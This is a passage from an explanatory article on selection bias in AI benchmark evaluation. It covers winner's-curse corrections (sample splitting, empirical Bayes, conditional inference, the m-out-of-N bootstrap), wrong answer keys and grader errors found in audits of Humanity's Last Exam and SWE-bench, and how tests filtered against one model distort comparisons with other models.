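Xu and colleagues tested the adjustment by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, picking the leader on one half, and scoring it again on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the leader's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points before the adjustment and 0.73 after it.

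Developers can also select among instructions given to one model. A tuner is software that tries many prompts on a set of benchmark questions and keeps the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a procedure that runs after the tuner has finished. SIREN freezes the shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. It uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other half to compute a weighted average of the prompts' scores. It then averages the results over ten splits.

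Zhang and colleagues tried two tuners with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. But the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule, which only slightly favors higher-scoring prompts. At the setting they used, a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and the average one.

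The weighted version avoids a strict choice of one winner because that makes the uncertainty hard to calculate when two prompts are nearly tied. A few questions can then change which one wins. In simulations, intervals based on a strict choice contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version.

Hu and Tang ran a self-improvement loop in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. The loop used the same questions for up to 20 rounds. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

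Some of the apparent gains were entirely false. When Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an already good instruction, accuracy in the loops with 16 questions appeared to rise by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and didn't change on the second.

### Sample splitting

The simplest correction is to split the results already collected, using one part to choose the prompt or category and the rest, in place of a fresh run, to report its failure rate. In the example of 1,000 identical prompts, the evaluator could rank the prompts on five runs and report the top prompt's failure rate on the other five, which would average 10%. This works for any method of choosing, however informal, as long as the two sets of results are independent and the second is not itself biased.

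Splitting the data makes both the choice and the estimate noisier, because each half contains less data. Hu and Tang tried a version in which the loop chose a rewrite using half of its 16 questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Final held-out accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the candidates are prompts, the evaluator can avoid most of this problem by ranking them on all ten runs and then making new runs of only the top prompt. A hundred new runs add 1% to the 10,000 already made and are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. Rerunning the top twenty prompts and reporting the worst new result would again overstate the failure rate, though by less. If all twenty have a true failure rate of 10%, the highest observed rate would be about 18.5% after 50 new runs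 of each.

Splitting the data fails when the second estimate is also biased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study cases where analysts can't observe the results of a new policy and use a statistical model to predict them. They simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment, but standard model-based methods still reported employment gains of around 60%. They also show in worked examples that training separate models on separate halves of the data doesn't solve the problem, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. In AI evaluation, a grader that makes the same mistake on every run introduces this kind of bias.

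### Empirical Bayes shrinkage

An alternative is to use the other candidates' results to judge how much of the top result is luck. Methods that do this are called empirical Bayes, and the beta-binomial formula for repeated screening runs is one of them. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines a general version that Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956. Suppose each measurement z equals a true value plus bell-curve noise with variance σ², and let f(z) be the density of all the measurements, in effect a smoothed histogram. The best estimate of the true value behind a particular z is:

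corrected value = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z)

Toward the right end of the histogram the counts fall, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the highest values. If all the candidates have the same true value, it moves every measurement to the common average. If the true values follow a bell curve with variance s², it multiplies each measurement's distance from the average by s² / (s² + σ²). The analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of the true values, because the histogram contains the necessary information.

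This requires no new runs, but the evaluator needs the results for all the candidates, the size of the noise, and enough candidates to estimate the slope in the thin upper tail. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) had to extend the method because its 326,060 medical results came from published abstracts, where striking findings are overrepresented. An evaluator who has only the prompts a model failed has the same problem, since the lower part of the histogram is missing.

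The formula also requires the candidates to be comparable. If one prompt with a real fault is among 999 ordinary ones, the formula will count most of the fault as bad luck and understate it. Hu and Tang found a related limit in their loops. With 16 questions, shrinking each accepted gain removed most of the overstatement on average over 151 runs, but the remaining error in individual settings ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high.

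### Conditional inference

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the estimate by accounting for the fact that the candidate won. Bastani and colleagues describe the general approach as estimating a candidate's performance conditional on the procedure having selected it.

The winner's measurement must be higher than the runner-up's. With two candidates and bell-curve noise, the analyst accounts for this by cutting off the part of the winner's curve below the runner-up's result. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the winner's observed result would be the median of the remaining curve.

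If the winner leads by three standard errors, the cut removes almost nothing and the estimate hardly changes. With a lead of one standard error, the estimate drops by about 0.3 standard errors. With a lead of only 0.1 standard errors, it drops by nearly seven, which for a failure rate would often mean a value far below zero. A narrow win is consistent with a very wide range of true values, so this method is least useful for near ties, where the winner's curse is strongest.

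Conditional inference uses all the data for both the choice and the estimate, and doesn't assume that the candidates resemble each other. It requires unbiased measurements with known noise and an exact description of the selection rule, and each new rule needs its own derivation. Evaluators can't use it if they browsed the results and picked a prompt that looked interesting, because they have no rule to condition on.

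### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

RULER estimates how much luck raises the top model's score by repeating the selection on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from existing data with repeats allowed. For a benchmark with N tasks, it draws a smaller number, m (268 when N is 500), ranks the models on those tasks, and measures how much the winner's score in the draw exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. It averages this excess over 5,000 draws, multiplies by √(m/N) because smaller draws are noisier, and subtracts the result from the leader's score.

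Drawing fewer than N tasks matters when models are nearly tied. Some of the gaps between their observed scores are due to chance. If we use a full-sized draw, we treat those gaps as real and underestimate how easily another model could have won. Smaller draws are noisier, which makes the chance gaps matter less.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population, but it allows any correlation between models on the same task. It requires every model's result on every task, but no new runs. It can overcorrect when one model is clearly ahead. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the winner's score was overestimated by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. The adjustment can also be too small when tasks are related. For Tau2 Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, it rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when Xu and colleagues allowed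 for correlation between tasks in the same subcategory.

They compared several corrections on 100 artificial benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score. The table shows the results for the top-ranked model, in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random error.

| Correction | Average overestimate left | Typical error |
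|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes (beta-binomial) | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap, m = N | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes did poorly here, probably because the 173 models differ widely in ability, which makes the fitted distribution broad. A broad distribution shrinks each score very little, even though the top models are close together. The typical errors are all similar because most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise, which only more tasks would reduce.

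These results don't carry over directly to a search for the worst prompt, where prompts replace models and runs replace tasks, so N may be only ten. The mathematical justification for the m-out-of-N bootstrap assumes a fixed number of candidates and a growing N, and a thousand prompts with ten runs each are far from that. The method is better suited to ranking a few large categories. For individual prompts, new runs of the top candidate usually take so little compute that a calculated correction is unnecessary.

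## How selecting failures collects wrong answer keys and grading errors

A benchmark's answer key is the list of answers that its grader accepts. If the key is wrong and the model is right, the grader records a failure, so an evaluator who keeps failures will collect items with wrong keys along with hard ones. Running the model again on these items doesn't correct this kind of error.

### The share of kept items with a wrong key

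Let e be the share of items in the pool with a wrong key, and f the model's true failure rate on the sound items. Assume that the grader always marks the model wrong when the key is wrong. Out of N items, the evaluator keeps N × e because of the key and N × (1 − e) × f because the model really failed. So:

share of kept items with a wrong key = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

| Wrong keys in the pool (e) | f = 20% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
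|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 2% | 9% | 29% | 67% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |

The problem grows as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the number of wrong keys stays the same. If 2% of all items have wrong keys, then 29% of the kept items have wrong keys when the model fails one sound item in 20, and two thirds do when it fails one in 100.

Stricter screening raises the share of kept prompts that have wrong answer keys. Suppose 2% of the prompts in the invented pool have wrong keys, spread evenly over easy and hard prompts. One screening run keeps 200 of these prompts and about 666 real failures, so 23% of the kept set has wrong keys. Requiring two failures in two runs removes most of the chance failures but none of the prompts with wrong keys, so their share rises to 45%.

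The formula slightly overstates the share if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key. On the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, leading models matched the original answer 8% to 20% of the time. If a model matches 20% of the wrong keys, the 67% in the table falls to 62%.

Errors in an answer key can also come in groups, especially when a program generates the answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of tax problems whose answer program ignored an instruction that one line could not fall below zero. Applying the instruction changed 27 of the 300 answers, so a model that followed it would have been marked wrong on all 27.

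### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

Humanity's Last Exam, which sent reviewers only questions that frontier models had failed, was especially exposed to this problem. Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, and a question with a wrong answer could pass the model filter as easily as a hard one. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and didn't have to check the answer fully. It describes an audit by the company FutureHouse, which judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. These errors remained after a public bounty program and after Phan and colleagues removed every error that participants had correctly reported.

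*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough revision. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question and answer, several frontier models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision, accepting 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that preserved what each question was meant to test, and in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labeled uncertain because the experts could not establish whether they were valid.

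Models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on those questions.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores. But we can use the two gains to roughly estimate how many questions had faults that did affect scores. If the corrected questions account for the whole improvement, dividing the overall gain by the gain on those questions gives their share of the exam, about 26% for most of the models. The original screen let through about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts. If later review removed good and bad questions at the same rate, a fault rate of only about 5% among the attempts could have made a quarter of the exam faulty.

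During the revision, Zhai and colleagues could send a question back to the experts when several strong models all failed it, and could use model answers as candidate corrections. They didn't treat agreement among models as proof that a key was right, but a wrong key that the models happened to match was less likely to be rechecked.

In a smaller study of the physics questions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) also found many faults. Of the 99 questions they examined closely, 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. They also dropped 11 questions during labeling because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that used one million would fail however well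 it reasoned.

### Hard, ambiguous or mislabeled

Screening can also favor items on which people disagree. Phang and colleagues filtered MNLI and SNLI, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Five people had labeled each item, and the majority label served as the key. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of the items, then removed the items that most of the classifiers got right. They did this with each of 18 language models. The stronger the language model, the less the annotators had agreed on the remaining items. Agreement was high on the items removed in the filter's first pass, regardless of the model.

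They offer three possible explanations and don't choose between them. The items may be hard enough that careless annotators get them wrong, ambiguous, or mislabeled. A hard item with a correct key belongs in the test, and a mislabeled one needs a new key. An ambiguous item has no single right answer, so correcting the key won't help. More careful annotation could help tell them apart. If the new annotators agree on the key, the item was hard, and if they agree on another answer, it was probably mislabeled. If they remain split, it is probably ambiguous.

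For items on which people genuinely disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers. Under a majority key, a model gets no credit for giving an answer that two of five annotators chose.

Models' answers can help find suspicious items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 multiple-choice items and flagged those where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the key. Their judge, GPT-5.4, rated 81% of the flagged items mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But the same pattern can appear when weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose a tempting wrong answer. Reviewers can therefore use the flags to decide which items to check first, but a flag alone doesn't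 justify changing a key.

### Automated graders and safety judgments

A grader that rejects correct answers has the same effect as a wrong key, and the formula still applies if e also counts these items. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists reviewed all 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on four benchmarks. They blamed the question or its key for 143 of the failures, the grader for 95 and the model for 12. The model had failed 74 of 100 questions on one of the benchmarks, PRISM-Physics, and the reviewers attributed none of those failures to it. The grader for another benchmark, PHYBench, compared the form of two expressions, so it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key was √6P/18, although the two are equal.

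Coding benchmarks grade a model's work by running software tests on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks (out of 500) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59% of them, even though three experts had reviewed every task when the benchmark was built. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the instructions.

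In safety evaluations, raters can disagree about a response without any of them having made a mistake. In an invented example, reasonable raters disagree about 3% of prompts, and the grader calls the model's response unsafe on half of those. On the other 97%, the model gives a clearly unsafe response 0.5% of the time. If an evaluator keeps every response that the grader calls unsafe, about three quarters of them will be contested cases. The set would mostly measure whether a model's behavior matches the grader's threshold for calling a response unsafe.

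Land and Bikel flagged 4% to 7% of the items they analyzed in the safety sections of three benchmarks. They had first removed items on which every generative model gave the same answer, many of which were clear safety cases. Screening for failures also tends to remove clear cases. An evaluator can show how much raters disagree by asking several people to rate each kept response and reporting how many called it unsafe.

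### Blind review of the key

Reviewers may look for reasons to reject an official answer if they know that every leading model gave a different one, and may find reasons to accept it if it is the only answer they see. It is safer for them to solve the question first, without seeing the official answer or knowing which models failed, and then compare answers.

Yeadon and colleagues show that a supplied answer can strongly influence AI reviewers. They gave seven models written solutions to physics questions and asked them to find errors. When the researchers presented a solution's wrong conclusion as the correct answer, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer. Supplying a false answer with a sound solution raised flagging by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model marked a correct step in the middle of the reasoning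 as wrong. These results concern AI reviewers, which many audits now use to prepare or check human work.

Some audits already include a blind step. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers judged each suspect task before seeing how models had attempted it. They could see the reference solution, though, and they reviewed only tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Mixing in unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a sound task broken.

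### Auditing passes as well as failures

If reviewers look for faulty questions only among the failures, their own mistakes can raise the score. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 sound questions, and reviewers mistakenly remove 10% of the questions they check. If they check only the 200 failures, they remove 20 and the score rises from 80% to 81.6%. If they check all 1,000 questions, they also remove 80 passes, and the score stays at 80%.

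The effect can be much larger when reviewers remove many items. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reviewers checked only the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a preliminary run. They saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, and removed the 86 questions they judged faulty. Of the 116 questions left, 104 had never been checked because the model had solved them at least once. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

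That second score is fair if the reviewers were right about all 86 and the 104 unchecked questions are sound. But on 13 of the 84 questions that two people reviewed, one blamed the benchmark and the other the model, so a third reviewer decided. If ten of the removed questions were sound and the model always failed them, its score would be about 72%.

Most of the improvement is probably real, because large gains also appeared when reviewers checked every question. In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter physics questions, they found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

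Checking passes also finds errors that make a model look too good. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the most common human verdict was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. A review of failures alone would tend to miss these tasks. When there are too many passes to check them all, reviewers can check a random sample. If they find no faults in 100 randomly chosen passes, the fault rate among all the passes is probably below 3%.

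Correcting bad items can also reveal model failures that those items had hidden. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary math word problems. On the original benchmarks, a developer could easily have dismissed those failures as errors in the answer key.

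## What happens when other models take a test built against one model

If an evaluator keeps the items that the construction model failed and then gives the test to several models, the construction model starts at a disadvantage, which its close relatives partly share, so two equally good models can get very different scores. Items that are unusually difficult for the construction model count mainly against it, while items with a wrong answer key count against every model that answers them correctly.

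### The expected failure rate of a second model

The evaluator runs the construction model, A, once on each item and keeps the items it fails, then runs a second model, B, on those items. If A and B fail an item with probabilities pA and pB, and random variation in A's run doesn't affect B's run, the probability that both fail the item is pA × pB. B's expected failure rate on the kept items is then E[pA × pB] / E[pA], by the same steps as for a fresh run of one model.

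The covariance of pA and pB, written Cov(pA, pB), measures how far the two models find the same items difficult. It equals E[pA × pB] − E[pA] × E[pB]. Substituting that gives:

B's expected failure rate = mean of pB + Cov(pA, pB) / mean of pA

If B is the same model as A, the covariance is the variance of pA, and this becomes the formula for a fresh run.

Suppose B has as many easy and hard prompts in the invented pool as A does, but whether a prompt is hard for B is unrelated to whether it is hard for A. Both models fail 6.8% of the time across the pool. One in ten of A's hard prompts is also hard for B, the same share as in the rest of the pool, so the covariance is zero. On the 680 kept prompts, A fails 37.3% of the time on a fresh run and B fails 6.8%. More runs won't remove this gap, because it doesn't come from luck in the screening run.

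B's result depends on how many of A's hard prompts are also hard for B:

| A's hard prompts that are also hard for B | B's failure rate on the kept prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
| One in ten (unrelated weaknesses) | 6.8% |
| Half | 20.4% |
| All | 37.3% |

In the top row the covariance is negative, and B does better on the "hard" test than on the whole pool. The selection can also reverse a ranking. A model with unrelated weaknesses and an overall failure rate of 10% would fail 10% of the kept prompts. It would look far better than A, although it fails about one and a half times as often as A in the whole pool.

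### Why related models share the penalty

Some items are difficult for nearly every model. Others are difficult for one model or one family of models, and statisticians call this part of the difficulty *model-item interaction*. An evaluator who keeps the items A fails collects both kinds. General difficulty lowers every model's score, difficulty specific to A's family lowers the scores of A and its relatives, and difficulty specific to A lowers only A's score.

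If these parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of pA, and a model's failure rate on A's failures increases with the variance of the parts it shares with A. For example, suppose the models have the same average and variance as in the invented pool, and that half of the variance in A's failure probabilities is common to all models, a quarter is common to A's family, and a quarter is peculiar to A. An unrelated model would then fail 22.0% of the items A failed, a relative would fail 29.7%, and A itself would fail 37.3% if run again.

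The same mathematics came up in software engineering in the 1980s, when engineers hoped that two programs written by separate teams would seldom fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others for any programmer. In this model, an input's difficulty is the chance that a program fails on it, and the chance that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. In their small worked example, a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs, but a second program fails on about 64% of the inputs that the first fails on. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than if the programs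 had failed independently.

A later version of the model covers teams that use different methods, and replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that when this covariance is negative, a pair of programs is more reliable together than two that fail independently. This is the software engineering counterpart of the top row in the table above.

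*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 349 language models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the leaderboard with 349, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Accurate models also tended to agree with each other, even when they came from different companies.

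An evaluator can't always tell from their names which models are related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

These figures measure whether two models choose the same wrong answer, while the covariance depends on whether they fail the same items. Errors in the answer key may also inflate the agreement between strong models. If the key is wrong and both models give the correct answer, they are counted as agreeing on an error.

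Image recognition provides a cleaner test of which errors related models share. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had misidentified them. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, correctly identified only 2.17% of them. The new model had played no part in the selection, so most of the loss in accuracy came from the design and training data.

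*Natural Adversarial Examples* also reports that the photographs reliably fooled other classifiers, and treats this as evidence of shared weaknesses. But the photographs mainly fooled classifiers no better than ResNet-50. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plotted scores on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level the gap between the two scores closed quickly as ordinary accuracy rose.

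### Eighteen models as filters

Phang and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of how the choice of construction model changes a ranking. Their filter, the one that left items with low annotator agreement, is a version of an existing method called AFLite. They adapted it so that the test items never help to train the filter. It works in rounds:

1. Train the construction model briefly on the task, and use it to turn every training item and test item into a list of numbers.
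2. Split the training items at random many times. After each split, train a simple classifier on one part, then have it predict the labels of the other part and of all the test items.
3. For each item, calculate the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove every test item whose share reaches a set threshold, along with a limited number of the most predictable training items.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few training items qualify for removal.

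The researchers used each of 18 models in this way to filter four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test items. They then tested all 18 models, now fully trained on each task, on every filtered version.

Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models, so the method works for an evaluator who only wants a harder test. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score 33%.

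However, the order of the models changed with the choice of filter, most severely on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order varied. A model usually fell several places on a test filtered with the same base model, and it never rose. The weakest models did not fall because they were already at the bottom of the ranking.

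Phang and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter leaves items so hard that models often do little better than chance. On the filtered MNLI and SNLI tests, all 18 scores fell within a range of about ten points, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Some of the reshuffling may therefore be noise rather than bias against particular models.

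Noise is a good explanation for the general reshuffling of ranks but a poor one for the drops of models tested on items filtered against them, because random changes should move a mid-ranked model up about as often as down. The size of those drops is hard to interpret, though, because when 18 models score within ten points of each other, a small handicap moves a model down many places.

### Two models change places on Adversarial NLI

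Adversarial NLI, by Nie and colleagues, shows the same effect on items written by people. The construction model was BERT in the first round and versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, in the second and third. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa after training only on SNLI and MNLI.

| Test | Construction model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | None | 86.7% | 90.8% |
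| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on both ordinary tests and leads by almost 48 points on the items that writers built against BERT. BERT leads in the second and third rounds, whose items were built against RoBERTa. Its second-round lead could be due to chance, but its third-round lead of nearly seven points on 1,200 items is too large for that. A reader who saw only the third round would wrongly conclude that BERT is the better model.

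This RoBERTa was not one of the construction models, which had been trained on additional data. Those models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. Their scores were above zero because the writers faced a randomly chosen member of a group of RoBERTa models on each turn, so an item had to fool only that member. Random guessing would have scored 33%. A model can score below chance here because the writers kept items on which its preferred answer was wrong, a selection that doesn't affect the accuracy of random guessing.

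Phang and colleagues later found the same pattern with a wider set of models on the development data from the same rounds. In the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance, RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. Nie and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to a whole class of models. Items that expose these weaknesses help developers repair that class but distort comparisons with other classes.

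### A panel of five models in M-GATE

Evaluators can try to avoid targeting one model by choosing items with several. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) did this for a test of grammar in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences with and without errors, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it. The five were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The team left out the leading models to avoid fitting the test to their particular weaknesses.

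Other linguists then checked the sentences without knowing which models had gotten each one wrong. For each language, the team chose the hardest 50 with errors and 50 without from the sentences that passed.

They score models with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of faulty sentences that a model flags, FN the faulty ones it misses, TN the correct sentences it accepts and FP the correct ones it wrongly flags. Then:

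MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a model that gets every answer wrong scores −1. A model that correctly judges 34 of 50 faulty sentences and 34 of 50 correct ones scores 0.36, which is the best result achieved on the test.

To measure the penalty, Burkert and colleagues left one model family at a time out of the choice of sentences. To leave out Meta, for example, they kept only the sentences that at least two of the other four panel models had got wrong, so that each would have qualified without Llama's answer. They then rescored every model on this subset and subtracted the average change for all the other models from the average change for Meta's. A positive difference means that the full test had put the family at a disadvantage.

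| Family | Panel model | Change in MCC relative to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | +0.07 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.01 |

A change of 0.11 is large on a test where the best score is 0.36. Much of the penalty comes from other models in the same families as the panel models. Grok 4.1 Fast isn't in the ranking, so the xAI figure comes entirely from later Grok models, which the linguists never consulted. When the team excluded the panel model from its family's average, the Meta figure stayed about the same and DeepSeek's fell only to +0.06.

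Burkert and colleagues conclude from the small figures for Google and OpenAI that the panel didn't distort the scores of the leading models. But the check probably understates the effect. Sentences that fooled more panel models were more likely to make the final selection, which included 62% of those that fooled two models and 81% of those that fooled three. Sentences that fooled Llama are therefore overrepresented even among those that qualified without it.

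Burkert and colleagues also broke ties by preferring sentences that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 got wrong. The check appears to clear these two models' families, but leaving out a panel model doesn't remove the two models' influence on which sentences were chosen. They acknowledge this and expect the effect to be marginal.

Comparing each family with itself on two sets of sentences is still a better method than comparing families with one another. *JMedEthicBench*, whose selection might favor the five families it used for screening, compared 15 models from those families with three outside models (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). Only two of the five families stood out with higher scores than the outside models, and both are known for strong safety training. This result can't rule out a bias across all five families, because a family that is less safe than the outside models could benefit from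 the selection and still score below them.

The sentences in M-GATE are also hard for models with no relative on the panel. The panel had no Anthropic models, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 0.36 on the test, against 0.89 on 541 sentences that the linguists had approved but not used. Part of that gap comes from how the team chose the 541, since each had fooled at most one panel model. But Fable 5 also did much worse on sentences that had fooled four or five panel models (−0.05) than on those that had fooled two (0.53), so many of the same sentences are hard for different companies' models.

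### A filter that worked for one model

In these examples, evaluators select failures to make a test harder. They can also use failures to clean a test, and then weak transfer causes a different error. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studies an exam for Ukrainian judges that has 11,990 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Many options are complete legal statements. Someone who knows the law might pick the right one without reading the question, because the others don't sound like real law.

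Ovcharov gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the answer options without the questions, in eight random orders per question. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. He removed the questions it answered correctly in at least five of the eight trials, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies, and kept 8,128. On those, with the questions still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Haiku's score alone would have wrongly suggested that models could no longer pick the right answers from the options.

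If we count choosing a wrong answer with the question hidden as a failure, the covariance formula explains both results. The filter raised Haiku's failure rate from about 62% to 80%. Averaging GPT-5.6's results on the kept and removed questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group, suggests that its failure rate rose only from about 40% to 49%. Haiku's failures carried over to GPT-5.6 too weakly for the filter to work on GPT-5.6.

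Haiku's low score also fails to transfer to other models, but it makes the exam look better than it is, whereas RoBERTa's low score on Adversarial NLI made RoBERTa look worse than it was. An evaluator who checks the cleaned exam with the model used to build it will conclude that models need to read the questions, but a stronger model can still find half the answers without them. GPT-5.6 may have earned some of its 96% on the kept questions in their normal form by recognizing the right option from its wording.

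A raw score with the questions hidden can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% because it chose option A 92% of the time, and A is correct slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score each model would get from its position preferences alone. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above that baseline and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.1 above, but the other ten models not used in the filtering were at most 1.5 above. In a second set of runs in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 points above its baseline and GPT-5.4 scored 10.5 above. Tests for memorization found no evidence that the models were recalling the published exam.

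The filter did find questions with a real flaw, since eleven of the twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% on the removed questions with the question hidden. Filtering with one model was almost enough for the weaker models but failed for the strongest ones. Ovcharov conjectures that a filter built with today's best models will fail against later ones.

Rewriting the wrong options didn't solve the problem either. Sonnet 4.6's score with the question hidden dropped to 16.8% when the wrong options were replaced with correct answers from other questions. That is so far below chance that a model could improve its odds by avoiding the option that looks best.

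The format of the options made more difference. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions have answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. With the questions hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%. This format protects a test without depending on any construction model, but not all material suits it.

### Whether such tests can serve as benchmarks

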